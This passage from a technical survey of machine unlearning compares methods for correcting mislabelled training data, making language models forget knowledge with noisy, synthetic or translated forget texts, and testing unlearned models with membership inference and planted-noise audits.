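With symmetric noise of 20% or 50%, using the flagged pictures gains at most about 1.3 percentage points over fine-tuning. At 80%, using them does harm, and on CIFAR-100 random relabelling is more than four points worse than fine-tuning. This makes sense because four-fifths of the pictures random relabelling trains on then have random labels, while fine-tuning uses only the 10,000 correctly labelled ones. MUNBa does best on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, with 79.7%. On CIFAR-100, its lead over fine-tuning is within the variation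 between runs.

For asymmetric noise, fine-tuning is enough. It raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%, and no method except retraining, at 93.3%, did better. NegGrad hardly changed the model, and accuracy was 89.5%. It used a learning rate 130 times lower than the other methods did, to stop the loss from growing out of control.

The case for using the flagged pictures is strongest with instance-dependent noise. Random relabelling beat fine-tuning at every noise rate, by 0.3 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning results varied a lot between runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the direction is consistent. The paper suggests that the network learns systematic mistakes from this noise, and that random labels disrupt them more effectively than further training on correct labels.

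Random relabelling also came close to retraining. At a 40% noise rate on CIFAR-10, it reached 92.0%, compared with 91.8% for retraining and 87.5% for the uncorrected model. At 50% on CIFAR-100, it was about three points behind retraining but took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. The paper describes the saving as roughly twentyfold, though these times give a factor of 13.

With the real labelling errors in Food-101N, the uncorrected model scored 71.3% and the retrained one 74.2%. Random relabelling recovered 62% of that difference in 41 minutes and fine-tuning recovered 53% in 36 minutes, while retraining took 422 minutes. The paper claims that all five methods substantially improved on the uncorrected model, but NegGrad scored 71.2%, slightly below that model.

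In the CIFAR tests, every method received a complete and correct list of the wrong labels. Removing only some of the wrong labels still helps, but the paper didn't test false alarms. In the filter example, the 1,000 missed labels should therefore do limited harm, but the effect of the 1,000 false alarms on these methods is unknown.

### Pictures that belong to no class

To test open-set noise, *Forget or Fine-tune?* replaced some CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. With 30% of the images replaced, the uncorrected model scored 95.1%, retraining without the CIFAR-100 images 93.8%, fine-tuning 93.3% and random relabelling 90.5%. NegGrad scored highest of the correction methods, at 95.0%, because it changed the model least.

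According to the paper, retraining is the wrong target here. A picture of a maple tree labelled "ship" doesn't contradict any picture of a real ship, and it may still help the network learn about edges and textures. Random relabelling can't help, because it replaces one arbitrary label with another.

Some of the figures look doubtful, however. The uncorrected model scored 95.11% whether 30% or 60% of its pictures were replaced, although it had far fewer genuine CIFAR-10 pictures in the second case. In another test, 30% of the pictures were replacements and another 30% had ordinary wrong labels. Removing both groups leaves 20,000 correctly labelled pictures, as does removing the replacements when they make up 60%. Retraining should therefore give similar results in both cases, but the paper reports 75.6% for the mixture and 91.0% for the replacements alone.

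Retraining fell far behind the uncorrected model's 89.3% on the mixture, but it would have beaten that model if it had also reached about 91%. Random relabelling and SalUn reached 89.2% and 89.3% there, so they didn't improve on the uncorrected model either. The result for purely open-set noise is more plausible, and it gives a company a reason to measure accuracy before deleting pictures that don't belong to any of the dataset's classes.

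### Unlearning and then relearning

Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *COLUR*, deal with a model that worked well until its developer trained it further on new data with many wrong labels. They keep a copy of the earlier model as a teacher, and the damaged model is the student. The method repeats these steps:

1. Run both models on the new pictures and find those on which their predictions differ.
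2. Calculate a joint confidence for each picture, $\sqrt{c_t c_s}$, where $c_t$ and $c_s$ are the highest probabilities that the teacher and the student give to any class.
3. If the models disagree and the joint confidence is at least 0.75, use gradient ascent to push the student away from its own prediction. The method first softens that prediction by spreading a little probability over all the classes.
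4. Find the pictures for which both models agree with the given label and have high joint confidence. Treat these labels as reliable.
5. For low-confidence pictures, replace the given label with a random blend of the two models' probabilities. Then blend each of these pictures, and its new label, with a reliable one.
6. Train both models on the blended pictures, and then on the reliable ones with slightly softened labels.

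Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives "dog" 0.8, the joint confidence is 0.85, so the student unlearns "dog". If the student gives "dog" only 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, the joint confidence is 0.73, and the picture goes to step 5. Averaging the student's probabilities with the teacher's (0.9 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog") gives a new label of 65% cat and 35% dog. Unlearning only weakens the wrong answer, and the correct one comes from the teacher, which learned it from clean data.

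Sui and colleagues tested COLUR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of flower and pet photographs. The table shows accuracy when half of the new labels were wrong. Unlike COLUR, the unlearning methods received the true list of wrong labels.

| Dataset | Before the new data | After the new data | Best unlearning method | Best label-noise method | COLUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 65.1% | 79.4% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
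| CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 60.2% | 63.9% |
| Flowers | 90.1% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Pets | 89.3% | 53.7% | 67.4% | 89.2% | 91.2% |

COLUR beat the other methods on all four datasets, but a company that still has the teacher, its earlier model, could go back to using that instead. Compared with the teacher, COLUR gained between 1.4 and 2.5 points on three datasets and lost 1.3 on CIFAR-100. It beat the teacher in every test with 10% or 25% of the new labels wrong, and did worse in every test with 75% or 90% wrong. On the flower dataset with 90% wrong, it reached 58.1%, 32 points below the teacher.

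COLUR is therefore most useful when the new data is mostly correct. The developer also needs a rough idea of the noise rate, because Sui and colleagues used a higher learning rate for the student when there was more noise.

### What unlearning adds to fine-tuning

Sui and colleagues also tested COLUR with parts switched off, again with half of the new labels wrong. Without the unlearning step, relearning alone raised accuracy on the flowers from 66.5% to 87.6%, and adding unlearning brought it to 90.5%. (The main results give 91.5% for the same setting.) On the pets, relearning raised accuracy from 53.7% to 90.1%, and unlearning added one more point. Relearning provided 88% of the improvement on the flowers and 97% on the pets. Unlearning without relearning reached only 67.3% on the flowers and 69.2% on the pets.

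The test doesn't include plain fine-tuning on cleaned data, so it can't show whether COLUR is worth its extra complexity. Sui and colleagues also give no running times.

Kodge and colleagues did include fine-tuning, with far less clean data than in the August comparison. They used 5,000 correctly labelled pictures for fine-tuning, and 1,000 correctly labelled and 200 mislabelled ones for SCRUB. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 86.2%, and SCRUB raised it to 86.4%, averaged over several kinds of noise with 10% or 25% of the labels wrong. SSD had almost no effect. SCRUB matched fine-tuning with a fifth of the clean pictures, which could matter to a company that has to check every label by hand. But finding good settings for SCRUB took about 675 trial runs, which can take more computation than retraining.

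Their own method, SAP, needs no list of wrong labels and only 16 trial runs. It feeds the 1,000 lowest-loss pictures through the network and measures the directions in which each layer's inputs vary. It then adjusts the weights so that each direction keeps a share

$$\frac{a v}{(a-1)v+1}$$

of its strength, where $v$ is the direction's share of the total variance and $a$ is usually 30,000. A direction with 1% of the variance keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one with 0.001% keeps 23%. The idea is that the network uses these minor directions to store wrong labels. SAP reached 87.7%, the best result of the four methods, but retraining on all the correct labels reached 92.3%.

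In a test on CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric label noise, preventing the network from memorising wrong labels worked better than removing their influence afterwards. Applying the unlearning method SAP to an ordinary model raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. A model trained with MentorMix, a method designed for noisy labels, scored 89.6% without any unlearning, and applying SAP to it added only 0.9 points.

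A company that has already trained its model should probably start by fine-tuning on the cleaned data. If the label errors depend on the images, random relabelling is also worth trying, since it takes about a minute on a dataset the size of CIFAR-100. A small set of hand-corrected labels is worth using too, since it helped more than task arithmetic on Clothing1M.

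## When the forget text does not match what a language model should forget

Companies often want a language model to forget a piece of knowledge, such as the plot of the Harry Potter novels. This is harder to locate than a mislabelled photograph, which is a single sample that a company can find and relabel or delete. The model may have learned the plot from thousands of documents that nobody can fully list, so the company collects some texts on the subject and unlearns those. These forget texts only approximate the knowledge, and some may never have been in the training data. They may also be incomplete or machine-written, and they may not cover the words or formats in which people later ask for the knowledge.

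### Forgetting on some texts and preserving on others

Most methods for language models adjust the weights $w$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}}(w;\,F) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(w;\,R).$$

The first loss is computed on the forget texts $F$. The second is computed on texts $R$ that represent what the model should keep, often ordinary Wikipedia articles, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second loss.

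Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a restrained form of gradient ascent. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forgetting loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right).$$

At the start, $r$ is 1 and a step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the gradient falls to 18% of its initial value once the text has become ten billion times less likely, which happens in a 500-token passage if each token becomes about 5% less likely. Plain gradient ascent would keep the full weight and damage the rest of the model.

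Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations in a middle layer towards a random vector when the model processes a forget text, and holds them at their original values when it processes a retain text.

### Masked, rewritten and watermarked text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, damaged the forget texts before unlearning and left the test questions unchanged. In one version they hid 30% of the tokens at random. In another, the model paraphrased each text. They also tried paraphrasing with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that marks a text as machine-written. They tested two watermarks, KGW, which favours words from a list that changes with the preceding word, and SynthID, which chooses each word through a tournament between candidates.

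The experiments with RMU used the model Zephyr-7B and the biosecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The experiments with NPO used MUSE, a benchmark that includes the Harry Potter books, and a model trained on those books. In the table, general knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The privacy score comes from a membership inference attack and should be close to zero.

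| Forget text | Biosecurity (RMU) | General knowledge (RMU) | Privacy score (NPO) | Retained book knowledge (NPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original | 32.3% | 56.9% | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| 30% masked | 33.8% | 56.3% | −49.4 | 55.3 |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% | −53.4 | 50.7 |
| KGW watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% | −53.5 | 56.9 |
| SynthID watermark | 32.2% | 56.8% | −48.7 | 56.4 |

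Guessing would score about 25% on the biosecurity questions, so unlearning with every version of the text removed most of the measured knowledge. Forgetting became noticeably weaker only when more than about 30% of the tokens were hidden. Strong watermarks also weakened forgetting somewhat. At its strongest setting, the KGW watermark produced clumsy, repetitive text, and accuracy after RMU was 37.6%.

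The models unlearned with damaged text also got nearly the same questions wrong as the model unlearned with the original text. The questions that both missed made up more than 93% of those that either missed. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 52%. But the overlap would also be high if the models gave the same letter whatever the question, which is possible given that they produced strings of symbols when prompted to continue a biology text.

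On the Harry Potter books, unlearning with any version of the forget text almost eliminated the model's ability to quote passages or answer questions about them. Wang and colleagues also report strong suppression of privacy leakage, but their table doesn't support this. Unlearning with the original text moved the privacy score 27% of the way to zero, and the rewritten text moved it only 7%. Membership inference attacks rely on traces of the exact training text, which a rewritten version doesn't reproduce. Damaged forget text may therefore be good enough for removing knowledge but not for hiding that someone's letters were in the training data.

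All this damage was accidental in kind, but a deliberately altered forget set could also leave a hidden trigger that restores the knowledge.

### Does unlearning follow the meaning or the key words?

Wang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that unlearning depends more on a text's meaning than on its surface wording. To test this, they had another language model pick out the words in each forget text that relate to biology, chemistry or disease. Rewriting preserved 94.5% of these key words, the KGW watermark 92.3% and masking 89.4%. Unlearning with the key words alone worked about as well as unlearning with the full texts.

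RMU may simply be disabling the vocabulary of a whole field, which would also explain these results. A list of key words names a text's topics but states hardly any facts about them. If the list works as well as the text, the test does not show whether RMU is responding to the text's meaning or only to its vocabulary.

Repetition would explain why masking does so little harm. If 30% of the tokens are hidden at random, a word that appears twice disappears 9% of the time, and one that appears three times disappears 2.7% of the time. With 60% hidden, these figures rise to 36% and 22%. Articles about one field repeat its terms often. But a date of birth or a dosage may appear only once, and masking 30% of the text would then remove it 30% of the time. The tests covered a broad field and a series of novels, so they don't show what happens with facts that appear only once.

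Translation is a harder test because it keeps the meaning and changes nearly every word. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, from English into four other languages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the facts in English and then made it unlearn two of the invented authors, using forget text in one language at a time. Their main method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer an answer like "I don't know" to the true one.

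Before unlearning, the model scored 93 on English questions about these authors. Unlearning with English forget text lowered the score by 90 points. Unlearning with the same facts in German lowered it by only 17, in Turkish by 16, in Russian by 13 and in Chinese by 7.

This suggests that preserving the meaning isn't enough, though it doesn't refute the results with rewritten text, because the method is different and the target is much narrower. Even a paraphrase in the same language can weaken unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and redirects its internal signals while it answers. On a small Llama model, the redirection still worked when calculated from paraphrased forget text, but less strongly.

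### Forget texts written by a language model

If key words and topics matter more than the exact text, a company might not need to collect documents at all. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start with only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity", and have GPT-4o-mini write the forget text:

1. The model divides the subject into 10 subfields.
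2. It lists 20 points for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. This gives 800 points.
3. It writes five short textbook chapters about each point, or 4,000 in total.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

They compared this synthetic textbook with the texts that experts had collected for WMDP, which they say can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to assemble. They also tried two cheap alternatives: asking GPT-4o-mini for key facts about the subject, and having it pick relevant passages from large public collections of text. For Harry Potter, they compared the textbook with excerpts from the novels.

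The score is half the percentage fall in accuracy on the unwanted subject, minus half the average percentage loss on three general benchmarks. A model whose biosecurity accuracy fell to chance, with no loss on the general benchmarks, would score about 32. The table shows the average score over six runs, which applied three unlearning methods to each of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Forget text | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
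|---|---|---|---|
| Collected by experts, or excerpts from the novels | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Passages picked from public text | 14.5 | 7.4 | |
| List of key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbook as comparable to the expert collections, which is fair for cybersecurity but a little generous for biosecurity, where the experts' text did better in five of the six runs. The largest gap was with RMU on Llama 3, where the experts' text reduced accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8% and the textbook reduced it only to 49.2%. On cybersecurity, one run that ruined the model's arithmetic worsened the experts' average, but the experts' text did slightly better in four of the other five runs.

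The most surprising result is for Harry Potter, where text describing the novels worked better than the novels themselves. This makes sense if the test asks for facts about the plot. A textbook chapter states such facts directly, while a page of the novel may be mostly dialogue. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because in two of the six comparisons the published table lists identical accuracies for both texts but different overall scores.

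Variety seems to help on some subjects. Asking for chapters directly, without the subfields, levels and points, made the text more repetitive. The score fell from 17.8 to 14.2 on biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 on Harry Potter, but hardly changed on cybersecurity. The text doesn't always need to come from a powerful model. In tests with one unlearning method, text from Mistral-7B worked about as well as text from GPT-4o-mini, although Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity text.

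Zhu and colleagues also used the benchmark questions to choose the best settings for each run. A company with a new subject to remove could generate the forget text from a single word but would still need a good set of questions to tune the method.

### The same fact in another format

A model trained to stop answering "When was Stephen King born?" may still choose 1947 from a list of years. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured this in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* by asking about the same 200 well-known people in plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions that required the answer letter by letter. The table shows how far each unlearning method reduced the probability of the right answer in Llama 3.

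| Method | Trained on | Plain question | Fill the gap | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Questions | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | Questions | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | Running text | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | Running text | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Refusal training and DPO work best on questions like those used in training. Gradient ascent and NPO work on both direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but they lower the probability of particular words, and a model can answer a multiple-choice question without those words by giving a letter such as "A".

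Comparing the columns directly exaggerates the difference a little, because a model can still pick the right option by chance. With four options, the probability can reasonably fall only from 71% to 25%. Gradient ascent achieved 31% of that drop and refusal training 9%, so the gap between formats remains. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that multiple-choice results can depend on whether the tester compares the probabilities of the letters or of the full answers.

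Ye and colleagues propose changing how the model represents the person. Their method edits one matrix to turn the model's representation of "Stephen King" into that of someone else, such as Donald Trump, so the model answers with facts about the wrong man. Targeting the concept helps, but the effect still depends on the question format. The edit reduced the probability of the right answer by 71% on plain questions but by only 24% on multiple choice.

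For *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote several questions about each of a set of claims from scientific papers, then divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims. On computer science papers, they trained the model OLMo to forget the first set by combining gradient ascent with training on retained questions. Accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the first set but only from 89% to 88% on the second. When they unlearned the second set instead, accuracy fell by 6 points on that set and by 16 points on the first. Forgetting was therefore less tied to the questions used for unlearning than the first result suggests.

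Llama 3 is a clearer exception. After Paul and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss to make it forget one set of medical questions, its accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on that set and from 56% to 15% on the other set. Its MMLU score also fell from 65% to 47%, so some of the wider forgetting was probably general damage.

Unlearning can fail when a question is reworded, even if its format stays the same. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that some paraphrased questions still got the right answer when the original no longer did. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods and report that all generalised poorly. They argue that a model made to forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son should also fail when the question uses Charles's full name, asks who William's father is, or asks for the birthday of Charles's son. Whether a company needs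 all of this depends on the request, since each step away from the original fact removes more knowledge from the model.

Some newer methods handle paraphrased prompts better. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that reworded prompts failed to recover what its method had removed. The gated method that weakened when the forget text was paraphrased also gave the same results on original and paraphrased questions.

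### The same fact in another language

Translated questions give less consistent results. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent on English or Japanese text removed the target knowledge almost completely in every language tested. But strong forgetting often reflected broad damage to the model. After NPO on Arabic text, the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep was 0.596 in Arabic and 0.030 on average in the other languages, so testing only in Arabic would have missed the damage.

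Forgetting spreads more easily between related languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found this in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, with much weaker effects between some languages and scripts. It also found that forgetting may spread from one language to another but not back.

Studies disagree on whether unlearning spreads more from languages with more training data to those with less, or the reverse. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, English forget text lowered the score of a model taught in Turkish by 55 points on Turkish questions, while Turkish forget text lowered the score of a model taught in English by only 16 points on English questions. They suggest that languages with more training data spread forgetting further. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports the opposite for one pair, where unlearning in Indonesian affected English more than unlearning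 in English affected Indonesian. A company can't yet predict the effect from the amount of training data alone, so it has to test each language its customers use.

### Why both results can be true

An unlearning method can still work when the forget text is damaged, yet fail when the questions are reworded. This is possible because the noisy-text tests change only the text the method trains on, while the format tests change only the questions.

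A little calculus shows why success in the first says little about the second. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a forget text, and $g_q$ the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer to a question. A small step of gradient ascent on the loss, with step size $\eta$, changes the second log-probability by about

$$-\eta\; g_t \cdot g_q.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the original text and $(0.95, 0.1)$ for a rewritten version. If the gradient for a plain question is $(0.9, 0.3)$, its dot product is 0.9 with the original text's gradient and 0.885 with the rewritten text's, so rewriting weakens forgetting on that question by less than 2%. A multiple-choice question about the same fact might have the gradient $(0.1, 0.9)$. Its dot product with the original text's gradient is only 0.1, so the model forgets a ninth as much on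 this question as on the plain one. Two forget texts can therefore have nearly the same effect on one form of a question even though neither works well on every form.

None of these researchers measured such products in a real model, and the formula covers only small steps. The results of Ye and colleagues fit the explanation well, and so does another finding by Xiang and colleagues that unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which turn the model's internal signals into words, and left most of the earlier processing intact.

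Other results limit how far the explanation applies. The forget text for WMDP consists of biology articles, yet RMU made the model fail multiple-choice questions, so a change of format doesn't always protect the knowledge. RMU disrupts internal signals across a whole field, which probably matters more than how a question is worded. The translation results also show that changing the training text can do harm. The experiment with the gated method is the most direct test because it varied both the forget text and the questions. The results showed the reverse pattern, with weaker forgetting from paraphrased text and no loss on paraphrased questions. The explanation therefore seems to fit methods that lower the probability of particular answers better than methods that redirect internal signals.

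Varying the forget text is probably worth the small extra effort for a company that uses NPO or refusal training. Paul and colleagues saw more forgetting for claims that had a larger number of differently worded questions in the forget set. The company should leave some formats and languages out of the forget text to check whether the forgetting extends to them.

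## How to test an unlearned model

Questions in a format left out of the forget text can show that a model still knows something it was meant to forget, but its scores need to be compared with those of a correctly unlearned model. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 84% accuracy on test photographs is a good result for an unlearned classifier.

### Choosing the reference

If the forget set is complete, the reference is a model retrained without it. If the company has found only 50 of its 500 poisoned photographs, a model retrained without those 50 still has the backdoor, so the reference has to be a model trained without any of the 500. Researchers can train that model because they plant the bad samples themselves, but the company can't because it hasn't found the other 450.

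The original model is the wrong reference when the deletion has shifted the data. In the MUBox comparison, Li and colleagues deleted all 5,000 training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class. Test accuracy was 93.2% before the deletion and 84.2% after retraining, because the retrained model gets every picture of the missing class wrong. One second-order method scored 93.2% and SCRUB scored 83.6%. Compared with the original model, the second-order method appears to have lost no accuracy and SCRUB almost ten points. But SCRUB is within 0.6 points of the retrained model, while the second-order method still recognises every deleted picture.

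Guo and Cao also say that comparing an unlearned model with the original model is misleading under distribution shift. They add that when a certified method's model scores higher than the retrained one, the method has typically added too little noise.

The original model is still useful as a control, because a test that can't detect the fault in the original model can't show that unlearning removed it.

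### Low accuracy on the forget set

The first section described three kinds of forget set on which the retrained model behaves differently: a whole class, a random sample, and samples the original model already got wrong. Li and colleagues measured the first two. They had no samples of the third kind, because their original model classified every training picture correctly. Their closest test used the 1,000 pictures with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on each forget set, which was 100% before unlearning.

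| Forget set | Retrained | SCRUB | SalUn | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole class | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 random pictures | 90.1% | 100% | 98.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 pictures with the highest loss | 67.3% | 99.2% | 75.9% | 40.6% |

(Another figure for the retrained model in the last row implies 38% instead of 67.3%, but the rest of the results fit 67.3%.)

An accuracy of 52% on the forget set would be far too high if a whole class had been deleted, and far too low if a random sample had been. SSD's low score on the random sample came from general damage to the model, since its accuracy on new pictures fell to 50%. L-CODEC, which applies a Newton update to selected weights, correctly scored 0% on the deleted class but only 10% on the test pictures.

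Low accuracy can also mean that a method removed more than the data it was meant to remove. When Li and colleagues deleted a fifth of the pictures in one class, the retrained model still classified 93.4% of the deleted pictures correctly. The model unlearned with SSD classified none of them correctly and lost about 11 points of test accuracy, which suggests that it had forgotten the entire class.

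For poisoned or mislabelled samples, the company also has to specify whether it is scoring against the false labels or the corrected ones. Agreement with the false labels should fall to the level of a model trained without the bad data, and accuracy against the corrected labels should rise to that model's level.

### Membership inference

The standard membership inference attack relies on the loss, which is usually lower for training data. The tester sets a threshold and guesses that every sample with a loss below it was in the training data.

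Suppose the tester has 1,000 forgotten photographs and 1,000 unseen ones of the same kind. The tester sets the threshold so that only 10 of the unseen photographs fall below it, a false-positive rate of 1%. The test result is the true-positive rate, the share of forgotten photographs that also fall below the threshold. A retrained model has seen neither group, so about 10 forgotten photographs should fall below the threshold. If 100 do with the unlearned model, it has kept a trace of some of them.

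The low false-positive rate matters because average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack recognises 100 of the 1,000 forgotten photographs with certainty and calls everything else unseen. It is right about those 100 and all 1,000 unseen photographs, so its accuracy is 55%. That looks close to guessing, even though 100 people have lost their privacy.

Testers can use signals other than the loss, but these often give conflicting results. Li and colleagues deleted 1,000 pictures from one class, then measured how many of them an attack classified as unseen.

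| Model | Judged by correctness | Judged by confidence | Judged by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Retrained | 6.6% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| PGU | 8.2% | 17.7% | 27.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.2% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| SalUn | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the classes. SalUn's model classified every forgotten picture correctly but with unusually high uncertainty, probably because SalUn trains on random labels. The retrained model scores below 20%, because most of the deleted pictures are easy for it to classify, and PGU comes closest to that score. Papers often treat a higher score as better forgetting, which would rank SalUn first on confidence and entropy, but its unusual uncertainty could reveal to an outsider which pictures the company had deleted. A fifth signal, a modified form of entropy, already classified every picture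 as unseen before any unlearning, so it couldn't measure anything in this test.

The standard loss attack also fails a control test. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 before unlearning, when the samples were still in the training data, and at low false-positive rates it did no better than chance. Most of the unlearning methods they tested then passed the attack, which is unsurprising because the original model would have passed too.

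More sensitive attacks require training hundreds of extra models, called shadow models, some with a given sample and some without it, to measure how the loss differs between the two groups. This takes far more computation than the retraining the company wanted to avoid.

### How distribution shift confuses the test

Suppose a company deletes most of its cat photographs, and the retrained model then misclassifies 40% of cats but only 10% of everything else. The tester compares the deleted cats with unseen pictures from all ten classes. The model gets 40% of the deleted cats wrong and 13% of the unseen mixture. A membership inference attack could therefore separate the two groups fairly well by looking at errors, even though the retrained model has never seen any of these pictures, because the errors help identify which pictures are cats.

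Comparing deleted cats with unseen cats solves this problem, because the retrained model should get about 40% of both wrong. Guo and Cao warn that ordinary membership tests can't separate real forgetting from such changes in the mix of classes. They instead use the same model to compare the forgotten data with unseen data, then repeat the test on the retrained model. A score of 50% means the test does no better than guessing.

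| CIFAR-10 test | Retrained model | Unlearned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton step | 56.00% | 53.27% | 2.73 points |
| Trust-region method | 55.83% | 54.43% | 1.40 points |

Guo and Cao describe scores closer to 50% as stronger unlearning. The Newton step does best by that rule, but their trust-region method comes closest to the retrained model's score. Closeness to the retrained model is the better measure here because that model, which was trained without the forgotten data, scores about 56% instead of 50%. Something other than memorization must therefore separate the two groups, most likely a remaining difference in their classes.

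The advantage of 1.33 points is small, however. If the test used all 8,000 deleted pictures and all 10,000 test pictures, sampling alone would give each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, and each gap involves two scores. On MNIST, the gaps were 0.89 and 0.79 points. Guo and Cao call the two methods nearly identical on this test. They attribute this to the large value they chose for the Newton step's Hessian scale parameter, a setting at which that method performs best.

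### Planting noise and looking for it

Pawelczyk and colleagues' audit avoids shadow models by marking the forget set in advance. It works as follows:

1. Choose some training samples at random, add a different pattern of Gaussian noise to each, and save the patterns.
2. Train the model on the whole dataset, including the noisy samples.
3. Run the unlearning method with the noisy samples as the forget set.
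4. For each of these samples, take the clean version and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, $g$. This shows which changes to the picture would raise the model's loss fastest.
5. Measure how well the gradient lines up with the saved noise.

If $\xi$ is the noise added to one sample and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, the score for that sample is

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

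If a model has never seen the noise, its gradient is unrelated to the noise. The score then follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the gradient is. A model that has kept a trace of the noise tends to have a lower loss on the noisy picture than on the clean one, so the gradient points slightly away from the noise and the average score falls below 0. The figures here leave out the minus sign because only the size of this shift matters.

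The trace in each sample is tiny. If a gradient consisted only of the noise, the score for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, would be about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55. Real scores average well below 1, so the audit needs many samples to detect the trace.

With 750 samples, the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{750}$, or 0.037. An average of 0.2 is therefore more than five standard errors from 0, clear evidence that the model still depends on the noise. Counting the individual samples that exceed a threshold gives much weaker evidence. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 2.33, and with an average of 0.2 only about 1.7% of samples exceed it. That is about 13 of the 750, and 7 or 8 would be expected by chance, so the difference could easily be luck.

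In one example, Pawelczyk and colleagues used noisy gradient descent to unlearn 750 pictures. The average score fell from 0.346 to 0.234, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. As a control, they calculated the scores with noise that had not been used in training, and the average was 0.013, well within one standard error of zero.

The table shows results for several methods on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% of the data to be forgotten. The last column is the share of forgotten samples that pass the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate.

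| Method | Test accuracy | Share passing |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 2.8% |
| Further training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% |

Further training left the trace unchanged but kept accuracy as high as retraining did. Neither accuracy nor the standard membership test would have revealed this failure. Noisy gradient descent came closest to removing the trace but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Gradient ascent also reduced the trace but ruined the classifier.

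For text, the auditor adds the noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The signal was weaker on GPT-2. When 2.5% of the film reviews were to be forgotten and the false-positive rate was 10%, 14.3% of samples passed the threshold before unlearning and 13.0% passed after SCRUB. SCRUB also reduced the model's accuracy by almost seven points.

Creating the noise and calculating the scores takes about half a minute for ResNet-18 and a minute for GPT-2. The auditor doesn't need to know the network's design or training procedure in advance. But the noise has to be in the data before training, so a company that discovers poison in a finished model can't audit that model this way and can only audit the unlearning method on another model.

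The audit also measures only how well a method removes small details of individual samples. EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the planted noise in a GPT-2 classifier but failed against the "Disney" backdoor in the text-generating version. A company worried about a backdoor therefore has to test whether that backdoor still works.

### Forget sets chosen to be hard

Results also depend on which samples the method must forget. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing random forget sets with the worst case, the set whose influence seems hardest to erase. To find it, they alternate between running a simple unlearning method on the current set and changing the set to favour samples on which the unlearned model's loss is still low. The search settles on a forget set after about 20 rounds.

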